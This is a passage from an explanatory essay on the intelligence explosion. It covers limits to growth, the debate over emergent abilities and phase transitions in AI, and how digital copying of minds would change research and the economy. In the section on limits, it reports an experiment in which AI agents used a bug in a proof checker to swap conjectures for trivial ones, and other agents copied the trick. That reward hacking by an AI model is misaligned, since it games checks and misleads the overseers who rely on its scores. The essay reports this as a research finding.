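- large groups of AI agents that are collectively more capable than any member
- recursive self-improvement

The routes are compatible, and progress on one may speed up the others. The report also lists seven possible obstacles: a shortage of data, growing demand for money and natural resources, the limits of current neural networks, the rising difficulty of research, an inability to form new concepts, a lack of good tests for superhuman systems, and a deliberate slowdown. It gives reasons why AI developers might overcome each one, and it leaves open which would halt progress and which would only slow it.

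Genewein and colleagues suspect that the rising difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly. A new human researcher takes years to train, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks. They acknowledge that the copies would still have to run experiments and collect data.

### Where growth would stop

Some of these limits are close. Developers may run out of high-quality text to train on later this decade. AI systems can produce their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. But the rules of chess determine who won, and most work has no such reliable test of success. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with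 a trivial one. Other agents soon did the same, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. If a self-improvement loop rewards passing a faulty test, a system's scores can rise for a long time without the system becoming more capable.

Money may also run short. According to the same report, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If this spending started at 1% of world output and kept growing at that rate, while the economy grew by 3% a year, it would exceed world output in just over five years. Only much faster economic growth could postpone that limit, so the economic loop is very important to the argument. Even if the money lasts, chips may sit idle for more and more of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips.

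Energy limits growth at two levels. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the largest training runs to grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs, probably well within a decade. The ultimate supply of energy is much larger. Humanity uses energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts with solar panels could provide a hundred times today's consumption. But an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level within seven years.

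Heat would become a problem too. If fusion plants generated half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Solar panels largely avoid this because they use energy that already reaches the Earth. Solar farms in space could collect more than a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, though each would take time to build and launch.

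Experiments slow all three loops because chip designers have to wait for prototypes and AI researchers have to wait for long training runs. Genewein and colleagues add that new scientific ideas may need physical experiments from the start. They think a modern model trained only on texts written before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because those texts contain neither calculus nor the idea of universal gravitation. If future discoveries depend on concepts that people don't yet have, AI may have to form those concepts from observations and wait for physical results to test them. Others may doubt this, since thinkers have sometimes developed new concepts long before anyone could test them.

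The physics of computation sets the most distant limits. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. Today's chips use far more, so there is a lot of room for improvement, and a computer that never erased anything could in theory go below this limit. The speed of light is harder to work around. A signal takes at least a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, during which a chip running at three gigahertz completes 3,000 cycles. Adding chips therefore increases total computing much more easily than it speeds up a single line of thought.

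The limit on software efficiency is unknown but probably high. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a very rough comparison in which language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If AI researchers could close that gap, software efficiency could double about 17 times before it matched the brain's, and the brain itself may be far from the best possible design. These doublings would not themselves require new factories, although the experiments needed to achieve them might.

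People could also stop the process long before it reached a physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The software loop could continue on existing chips, but the production loop needs land, power lines and building permits, which governments and communities can refuse.

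## Do AI capabilities jump, as matter does in a phase transition?

The growth models in the earlier sections are smooth. Even a curve that rises to infinity passes through every value on the way. But many researchers have reported that particular AI abilities appear suddenly once a model is large enough or has trained for long enough, and they often compare this to a phase transition, such as water boiling.

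In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's collective state as some condition, called the control variable, changes smoothly. When water boils, the control variable is temperature. Physicists describe the state with an order parameter, a quantity that differs between the phases, such as the density of water or the magnetisation of iron.

At 100 °C and ordinary pressure, water turns into steam that is about 1,600 times less dense. Because the density jumps, physicists call this transition discontinuous, or first-order. Discontinuous transitions often show hysteresis, meaning the system changes at one point as a variable such as temperature rises and at another as it falls. Ice melts at 0 °C, for instance, but very pure water can stay liquid far below that.

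As iron warms, its magnetisation shrinks without a jump, reaching zero at about 770 °C. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition. It is still abrupt, because the magnetisation changes extremely quickly near this critical temperature. In the simplest theory, magnetisation is proportional to the square root of the number of degrees below the critical temperature, so cooling iron by 0.01 °C from that point produces a tenth as much magnetisation as cooling it by 1 °C.

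Strictly speaking, only infinitely large systems have phase transitions. The average properties of a few atoms always change smoothly, and the change gets sharper as the number of atoms grows. A full kettle contains about 10^25 molecules, so nobody could detect the remaining smoothness.

Random networks have a similar threshold, called percolation. Suppose we connect a very large number of points at random, with an average of c links per point. A point lies outside the largest cluster only if none of its neighbours is in that cluster, so the share S of points inside the cluster satisfies S = 1 − e^(−cS).

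| Average links per point (c) | Share of points in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |
| 3.0 | 94% |

When points have fewer than one link each on average, the network contains only small clusters. Just above that threshold, one cluster starts to include a sizeable share of the network. In a network of a thousand points, the threshold is blurred because the largest cluster already contains about a tenth of them at c = 1. With a million points, it contains about a hundredth, so the threshold is sharper.

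In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson drew on such collective behaviour to argue that scientists cannot work out how everything behaves from the fundamental laws, even though everything obeys them. He wrote that psychology "is not applied biology". His main idea was broken symmetry. The forces between the atoms in a magnet favour no direction, for example, but the magnet as a whole points one way. Anderson thought physicists had begun to understand in general how differences of quantity become differences of quality.

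A literal phase transition in AI would require a control variable that researchers could change smoothly, such as the number of training steps, and an order parameter that describes how the model works internally, not just its test score. The change would also have to get sharper as models grew. According to *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026), only jumps and hysteresis can show whether a transition is discontinuous or continuous. Hysteresis is hard to test for when the control variable is size, because developers train each size of model separately and can't grow and shrink one model the way a physicist can heat and cool water. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the terms "order parameter" and "critical value" for neural networks, but as an analogy.

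### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the comparison in AI research. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and describes its appearance as a phase transition. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

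In another test, models had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that they had chosen the wrong design or training objective. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no such change of design. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that still larger models might gain more of them.

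In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers' choice of metric had created most of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the share of correct answers is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

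| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 has eliminated most of its errors but still fails nearly nine questions in ten. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.50 would usually score zero and seem to lack the ability.

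Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance in multiplication and addition improved smoothly with size. When they kept the harsh metric but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there. They also made vision models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh metric. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent fitted the published results well.

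The gaps between model sizes also matter. In their mathematical model, the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token, falls as a power of the language model's size. If the loss is inversely proportional to size, the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 90% as size increases 22-fold. Longer answers move this rise to larger models, but don't make it any steeper on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for size. The GPT-3 models they tested went from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion, a 26-fold increase, so this gradual rise could fall almost entirely between two neighbouring points on the graph.

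### What a smoother metric can hide

Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement as emergence. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that marking a choice right or wrong is also discontinuous. When they scored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

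*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options per question, a model that always chooses option A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated, but neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth improvement in the Brier score could therefore hide a sudden improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure.

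That paper defines emergence by training loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Some abilities still appeared at a threshold loss when the researchers used continuous metrics. This suggests that size matters mainly because it helps a model predict text better, but it doesn't explain why there is a threshold.

Many of the reported abilities may also have a common cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the instructions. If they are right, a single improvement to in-context learning could raise scores on many tests at once.

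*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, accepts that metrics explain some reported jumps, but says that others appear in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during training. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour correspond to real changes in how a model works.

### Jumps during training

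Researchers can study such changes more directly by following one model through its training. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers often study it with clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because numbers wrap around after 12. A small network soon gets every sum in its training set right, while its answers to other sums are no better than guesses. If training continues, sometimes for a hundred times as long, its accuracy on the other sums eventually rises rapidly to almost 100%.

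In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and to add them by rotation. This mechanism had developed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still flat. Accuracy jumped when a part of the training procedure that favours small parameters removed the memorised answers.

This explanation is only partial. In ordinary runs, the overall size of a network's parameters is a good predictor of when grokking will happen. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports experiments in which networks generalised even though their parameters were held at a size where ordinary networks never generalise, so parameter size gave no warning.

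Language models go through a similar change when they form induction heads, which let them continue a pattern they have seen earlier in a text. If an article has mentioned "Heinz von Foerster" and later reaches "Heinz von", an induction head makes "Foerster" more likely. First, another part of the model, a previous-token head, records which token came before each token. The induction head then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Researchers think induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

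Howe measured this change in Pythia, a family of openly published models with saved copies from many stages of training. After about one billion tokens of training, repeating a random sequence made the right token only about 2% more probable the second time. In the next saved copy, after about two billion tokens, the repetition made the right token about 16,000 times more probable. The previous-token head had already formed by the earlier stage. The saved copies are too far apart to show how sudden the change was, but a billion tokens is a small part of a language model's training.

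Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found evidence that such jumps occur when a model learns particular attention patterns. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting points. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. When it appeared, the probability of the right answer and the model's attention to the relevant earlier tokens both rose abruptly. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the attention patterns were a cause of the ability.

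Baherwani and colleagues also built an artificial task that shows why learning can come in steps. The network had to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help predict the output, so partial progress doesn't reduce the network's error. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. When they directed its attention to the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

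A model can learn in such jumps while its overall loss falls smoothly. If it acquires ten thousand small skills at different times, each one barely changes the overall loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from mathematical models in which abilities come in discrete units. Smooth overall progress is therefore no evidence that individual skills develop smoothly.

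### Chance and thresholds

Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can mistake luck for a threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models with different random starting points to add long numbers. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. The same two groups appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the harsh metric had not created them.

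Both sides of the earlier dispute were therefore partly right. An individual model either has the skill or lacks it, so one model may fail completely and the next size up succeed. But the probability that a model has the skill can change smoothly with size. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No model succeeded below a minimum size, such as three layers, and some did above it. This minimum was much smaller than the size at which most models succeeded, so a company that trained one model of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

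Supercooled water behaves similarly. When many small droplets are slightly below their freezing point, each one is either liquid or frozen, and the frozen share rises smoothly as time passes or the temperature falls. The resemblance makes a discontinuous transition plausible, but the comparison is mine, and nobody has shown that the range of sizes with mixed results narrows in larger systems, as it would in physics.

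*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a possible explanation for such thresholds, based on percolation in a network. Each point in the network is something the model has learned, such as a rule of grammar, and a link between two points means that the model can combine them. At first, the model knows many separate facts that it can't put together. Once there are enough links, a large connected cluster forms, and tasks that need many pieces at once become possible. Steady learning would then produce an abrupt gain, as in the table. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework* arrives at an equation of the same form for abilities whose parts strengthen one another.

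*From Approximation to Emergence* also covers the closest match to the physical definition, a simplified model of in-context learning. Mathematicians let the number of dimensions in the problem, the length of the prompts and the variety of training tasks all grow without limit, in fixed proportions. The model memorises its training tasks when they have little variety, but learns to solve new ones when they have enough. It fits the definition in having a control variable (the variety of tasks), two distinct states and an infinite limit, but it is much simpler than a working language model.

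### Forecasting a jump

An abrupt change can still be predictable if something measurable happens first. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and tracked when each formed the previous-token head that induction heads depend on. The time it formed predicted when the model would learn to copy, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. The training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn to copy equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had practically begun.

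He then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. It gave the right interval for all ten models of a different width, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. But in a language he designed to trigger false alarms, where previous-token heads were useful for another reason, it raised one for all ten models that he had prevented from learning to copy. Combining the rule with an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms.

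These results are from one researcher's preprint and concern very small models. They show that a jump can be predictable, but the method requires knowing in advance which ability to look for and which internal mechanism it depends on. Nobody knows which mechanism the ability to design a good experiment depends on, so researchers can't yet use the method to predict jumps in the abilities that would matter most for an intelligence explosion.

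### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The most striking recent jump on a test came in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced small computer games that players have to work out without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and OpenAI's best model scored 0.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Over the same months, Epoch AI's broad index kept rising at about the same steady rate as before.

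Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Each level's score is the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline. A model that completed every level would score 4% with five times as many actions as the human, 25% with twice as many and 64% with 1.25 times as many. The test stops a model that takes more than five times as many actions as the human. Later levels also count for more, and a model can't reach them without finishing the earlier ones. Gradual improvement would therefore produce very low scores for a long time and then a rapid rise.

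The software around the model, called the harness, also makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that offers similar features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the arrival of artificial general intelligence based on that figure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without help and 97.1% with a specially designed harness, though the same harness did not improve its score on another game. Some of the necessary ability was therefore already present in March, but the standard test could not measure it.

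But the scoring and the harness probably don't explain everything. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people do. If so, squaring the efficiency makes little difference on the levels a model completes, and the score mostly reflects how many games the model has understood. ARC Prize considers Astra a step change in capability, though it doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Six months is long enough for a fast but gradual rise, so we can't tell from the two scores alone whether the change was sudden.

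Epoch's index can still rise steadily because it combines many benchmarks, and models progress fastest on different ones at different times. It would jump only if many abilities improved together. That could happen if they all depended on one missing component. Many tasks may depend on in-context learning, for example.

### Jumps without feedback, and feedback without jumps

None of these jumps required AI to improve AI. The networks that learned clock arithmetic or formed induction heads were not used to design their successors. A sudden gain on a benchmark is therefore not evidence of an intelligence explosion, even when it is real. An explosion also doesn't require a sudden gain. In the earlier table of growth exponents, the curve with p = 1.5 rises smoothly from 1 to 400 in 19 years.

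A jump could still affect the feedback loop if the new skill, perhaps judging which experiments are worth running, removed a bottleneck. If AI already did nine-tenths of AI research almost instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the speedup to tenfold, as in the earlier bottleneck example. A new model that could suddenly do half of that remaining work just as quickly would raise the limit to twentyfold.

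Whether research then kept accelerating would still depend on the returns to research and the supply of compute. If returns were high enough, the jump would bring forward an acceleration that gradual progress could also have started. Otherwise the faster pace would not last.

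## How does a change of substrate differ from growth in capability?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is about how fast AI becomes more capable, while the hypothesis of a change of substrate and scale is about what intelligence runs on and how much of it there is. Either change can happen without the other. For example, if most of the world's thinking moved from nerve cells to chips, that would be a radical break even if no machine ever surpassed the best human minds.

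| | Thinking stays in nerve cells | Thinking moves to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capability stays the same | ordinary life | a copied brain running at human speed |
| Capability grows | writing, science | AI that surpasses people |

Writing moved some human memory onto clay and paper, and science let people build on one another's results, but nerve cells still did the thinking. A perfect software copy of a person's brain, running at normal speed, would be no more capable than that person. Today's AI systems belong partly in the last cell, because they outperform experts at some tasks but still fail at others that people find easy.

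### Can a mind run on a chip?

Substrate independence is the idea that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. Arithmetic is a simple example because a sum has the same answer on an abacus and on a phone. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer could calculate everything in nature, including the human mind, though he says his conclusions seldom depend on this assumption.

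The most direct test would be a brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, write software that models each cell and its connections, and run it on a computer. They are a long way from doing this for a person. By 2024, they had mapped the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion. A map is also not enough on its own. Biologists have had one for a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour in software, partly because the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts.

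In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined the transfer happening gradually. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. If they feel no difference, the surgeon removes the layer, then repeats the process until the skull is empty, with the patient still talking.

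AI developers have made more progress without copying brains. Translation, programming and proving theorems once happened only in nerve cells, and language models now do all three on chips. This is good evidence that those abilities are substrate independent, though not that everything a mind does is.

### What a digital substrate changes

The figures below are approximate. Hutter cites the range for the brain's operations per second, and the chip figures are for a typical AI chip of the early 2020s.

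| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Basic speed | neurons fire up to a few hundred times a second | chips complete 1 to 3 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | up to about 120 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Operations a second | 10^15 to 10^16 | about 10^15 per chip |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts per chip, about a gigawatt for a very large data centre |
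| Time to add a skilled worker | about 20 years | minutes or hours, if chips are free |

A chip cycles about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, but AI does not think ten million times as fast as a person, because a language model must perform billions of operations for every word. Many models write 50 to 100 tokens a second, perhaps 15 to 30 times as fast as a person speaks.

The brain is far more energy-efficient. On these figures, matching one brain would take one to ten chips, which would use 35 to 350 times as much power. With servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could power about 700,000 chips, equivalent to 70,000 to 700,000 brains. The same power would be enough for 50 million biological brains.

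Chips have their main advantages because a trained AI model is a file. A company can train a model for months and then load it onto any number of suitable machines, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Human experts can't copy their skills into students, who each have to learn from the beginning. The number of copies of a model can rise tenfold in a day if there are enough chips, whereas the human population took more than thirty years to double even at its fastest.

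Developers can also save a copy of a model mid-task and resume it a month later with nothing forgotten. They can change one part of a model, compare it with an unchanged copy and undo the change if it does harm. Nobody can do that with a brain, and being able to do it makes deliberate self-improvement much easier.

Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, thousands of chips run the same model on different data and combine the resulting adjustments, so every copy learns from all the data. Copies already in use can read one another's notes very quickly, but it is harder to merge what two of them have separately learned into one set of parameters. Any flaw in the original also appears in every copy.

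### 100,000 copies at ten times human speed

Suppose a company has an AI system exactly as good as one skilled researcher. It runs 100,000 copies, each ten times as fast as the person but no more capable than the original system. Together they do a million years of research in a calendar year. If they also work day and night, they do as much as about 4.4 million people working ordinary hours, which is roughly half of the world's full-time researchers by UNESCO's count.

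Different combinations of copies and speed can do the same amount of work, but they are not equally useful. The last column shows how long each would take to finish a chain of reasoning that would take one person ten years, when each step depends on the one before.

| Copies | Speed | Years of work per calendar year | Time for a ten-year chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | human speed | 1 million | 10 years |
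| 100,000 | 10 times | 1 million | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 1 million | 5 weeks |

Extra copies don't shorten the chain. They also duplicate one another's work, which the parameter λ in Jones's equation describes. If λ is 0.5, 100,000 copies advance a field about 316 times as fast as one copy. Running them all at ten times the speed raises this to about 3,160 times, while a million copies at human speed would reach only 1,000 times.

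Experiments reduce the benefit of speed. If one year of a ten-year project consists of waiting for results, copies that work ten times faster finish the other nine years of work in about eleven months. The whole project then takes 1.9 years, instead of the one year it would take if the experiments sped up too.

We can't say with much confidence how much hardware the company would need. In 1998, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^14 operations a second. He started from programs that detect edges and movement about as well as the retina does, and scaled up to the size of the brain. On his figure, the company would need about 100,000 chips, a seventh of the chips in the one-gigawatt data centre. On the highest of Hutter's figures, it would need 14 such data centres. An AI that is not a copy of a brain could need much more or much less computation than a brain.

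### Faster is not always more intelligent

Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion. He reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, a stricter meaning than Chalmers's. To separate the two kinds of explosion, he imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, with ordinary people watching from outside.

First, suppose that engineers speed up the whole virtual world, both the minds and their surroundings. The insiders notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. At a thousand times normal speed, they would wait almost three hours of their own time for a person to take ten seconds to answer a question. The outsiders see a society that moves too fast to follow. For a while, they can record it and play it back slowly. Later even that fails, and the society may begin to look like random noise, because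 perfectly compressed information has no visible pattern. Neither group has observed an intelligence explosion, since the insiders have had an ordinary history and the outsiders could not understand what they saw.

Engineers could instead use the extra computing power to add more minds. The society might then produce more inventions each year, but no individual would become more intelligent. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might become more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he doubts that this continues without limit. He sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions.

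Speed starts to look like intelligence when minds get faster but their surroundings do not. The minds have more time to think between events, so they make better decisions, as a chess player does with an extra hour. But they also receive less new information for each hour of thinking. And more thinking time is useless in noughts and crosses, where even a child can learn the best strategy. Intelligence likewise has a maximum in Hutter's formal theory, though no real computer could reach it, and he doubts that humans are close to it.

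Hutter seems too pessimistic about what outsiders could observe. People can see that a chess program wins without following its calculations, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person understands. As long as the insiders answer questions, outsiders can measure their abilities by setting problems whose solutions are easy to check. Hutter also thought that an intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. He didn't estimate the returns to research, and later estimates are too uncertain to show whether he was right.

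Where the computing power comes from may matter more to outsiders. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but in an outward one they would have to compete with the machines for land, energy and materials. Growth in the number of machines could therefore endanger people even if the machines had stopped getting more intelligent.

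### An economy of copied people

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. The book is the most detailed account of a change of substrate without a large gain in individual intelligence. Hanson assumes that ems have human minds, with human habits and limits, and uses standard economics to work out what would happen if companies could copy workers.

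Wages fall first. Suppose a skilled engineer earns $50 an hour and running an em of her costs $1 an hour. Making more copies is profitable until competition between them brings the wage down close to $1. Employers want only the best workers, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human. Many are short-lived copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

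Because factories can make workers as quickly as other machines, the economy doubles about every month, far faster than in any growth mode in Hanson's history of the world economy. This growth comes almost entirely from the number and speed of minds. The em era might last only a year or two in calendar time, though a fast em would experience it as a thousand years or more.

Hutter expects easy copying of minds to change values as well as wages. People value life partly because it is hard to replace, and someone with a backup from yesterday might take risks that would otherwise be foolish. He thinks societies may come to accept freezing, altering or deleting minds, much as they accept doing this to software.

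Hanson's forecast depends on emulation arriving before other kinds of human-level AI, which looks much less likely than it did in 2016. Some of his economics would apply to any worker that companies can copy, including an AI that does research. But emulations have human motives because they come from human brains, and an AI trained on data may not.

### Is digital information a major transition?

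In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the rise of machines to an earlier change of substrate proposed by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, in which life began in clay crystals and DNA later took over. Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA in turn. The clay theory remains speculative, but biologists have a more widely accepted account of such changes.

Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, suggested that living things became more complex through a series of rare events that changed how they store and transmit information. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, list the eight original transitions, which start with the grouping of replicating molecules inside compartments and end with the change from primate societies to human ones. The origins of complex cells and of multicellular bodies fall in between.

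In many of these transitions, things that could once reproduce independently also lose that ability and can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but they can no longer live outside a cell.

Some transitions have only the first feature. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes the criticism that human language lacks the second, since people who learned to talk did not merge into a larger organism. For the same reason, *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* calls the list of transitions a mixture of different kinds of event. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, defends the mixture and points out that nobody claimed every transition had every feature.

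AI therefore faces two separate tests, one about information and one about individuals. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) argue the case on information in *Information in the Biosphere*. The digital share of the information people stored with technology rose from less than 1% in the mid-1980s to more than 99% thirty years later. By 2014, the total stored was about 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. DNA copying makes about one error per 100 million to 10 billion letters, while digital systems can make as few as one per 10^17 bits.

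Gillings and colleagues also calculate that digital storage could match all the DNA in every cell on Earth in about 110 years if it grows by 38% a year, the top of their range, or in about 135 years at 30%, the bottom. The comparison shows little about intelligence, because most of that DNA consists of repeated copies and much of the digital total is video.

Processing is more relevant, and machines started much further behind in it. According to UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second in 2007, and one human brain produces at most about 10^17 nerve impulses a second. By that crude measure, all those computers equalled 64 people. The one-gigawatt data centre above performs about a hundred times as many operations as those computers did, though the operations are simpler.

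Digital technology probably meets the first test. It copies information faster and more accurately than anything before it, and AI can act on that information without a person reading it. But it did not greatly widen the range of possible messages. DNA and language already had what Szathmáry calls unlimited heredity, which means that a system has far more possible messages than there could ever be individuals to carry them.

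### Could people and AI become one individual?

The second test requires a new unit that reproduces as a whole. The biologist Paul Rainey thinks people and AI could form one. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that outside rules can make a group evolve as a unit before its members have any tendency to do so.

He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, that were otherwise identical except that green grew slightly faster. His colleagues put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every two days, they discarded half of these communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, which glows yellow, both strains survived because selection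 between groups had overcome competition within them.

For people, the outside rule could be a law. If every child had to receive an AI device with the contents of the parents' devices, families would pass on human and AI together as a pair. Some pairs would have more children than others, so natural selection would act on the pair. Rainey expects that the partners would become increasingly dependent on each other, until the law was no longer necessary.

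The mechanism is coherent but very slow. Ten human generations take more than 250 years, while AI companies replace their models within months. Rainey (2026) suggests a faster version in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. If a business stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The new business would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour the businesses that copied themselves best. Employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the system's routines.

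Rainey warns that, under evolutionary theory, the partner that started such a union will not necessarily control it. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes to the cell around them. People could likewise end up essential but subordinate.

None of this has happened yet. Rainey describes current AI as persisting "without independent reproduction". People decide which models to copy, build the chips, run the power stations and write the contracts. Gillings and colleagues compare a computer without energy or instructions with a starving animal. The comparison is weak, because an animal has the means to find food and produce young, while a data centre can't build another data centre. People can still have children without AI, and AI has never been able to reproduce alone, so neither partner has lost that ability.

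However, dependence on people would not by itself rule out a transition, since mitochondria depend completely on cells and still took part in one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* states that, for a transition to occur, human–AI systems must vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection can act on the whole. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even then the result need not have a single mind. An evolutionary individual is a unit of selection, which does not require unified thought.

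### A society instead of a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. They reject the picture of one giant mind that improves itself. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language let each generation build on the last. Writing and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate work over longer periods than any member could follow. For example, a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not understand the economy that his records helped to run.

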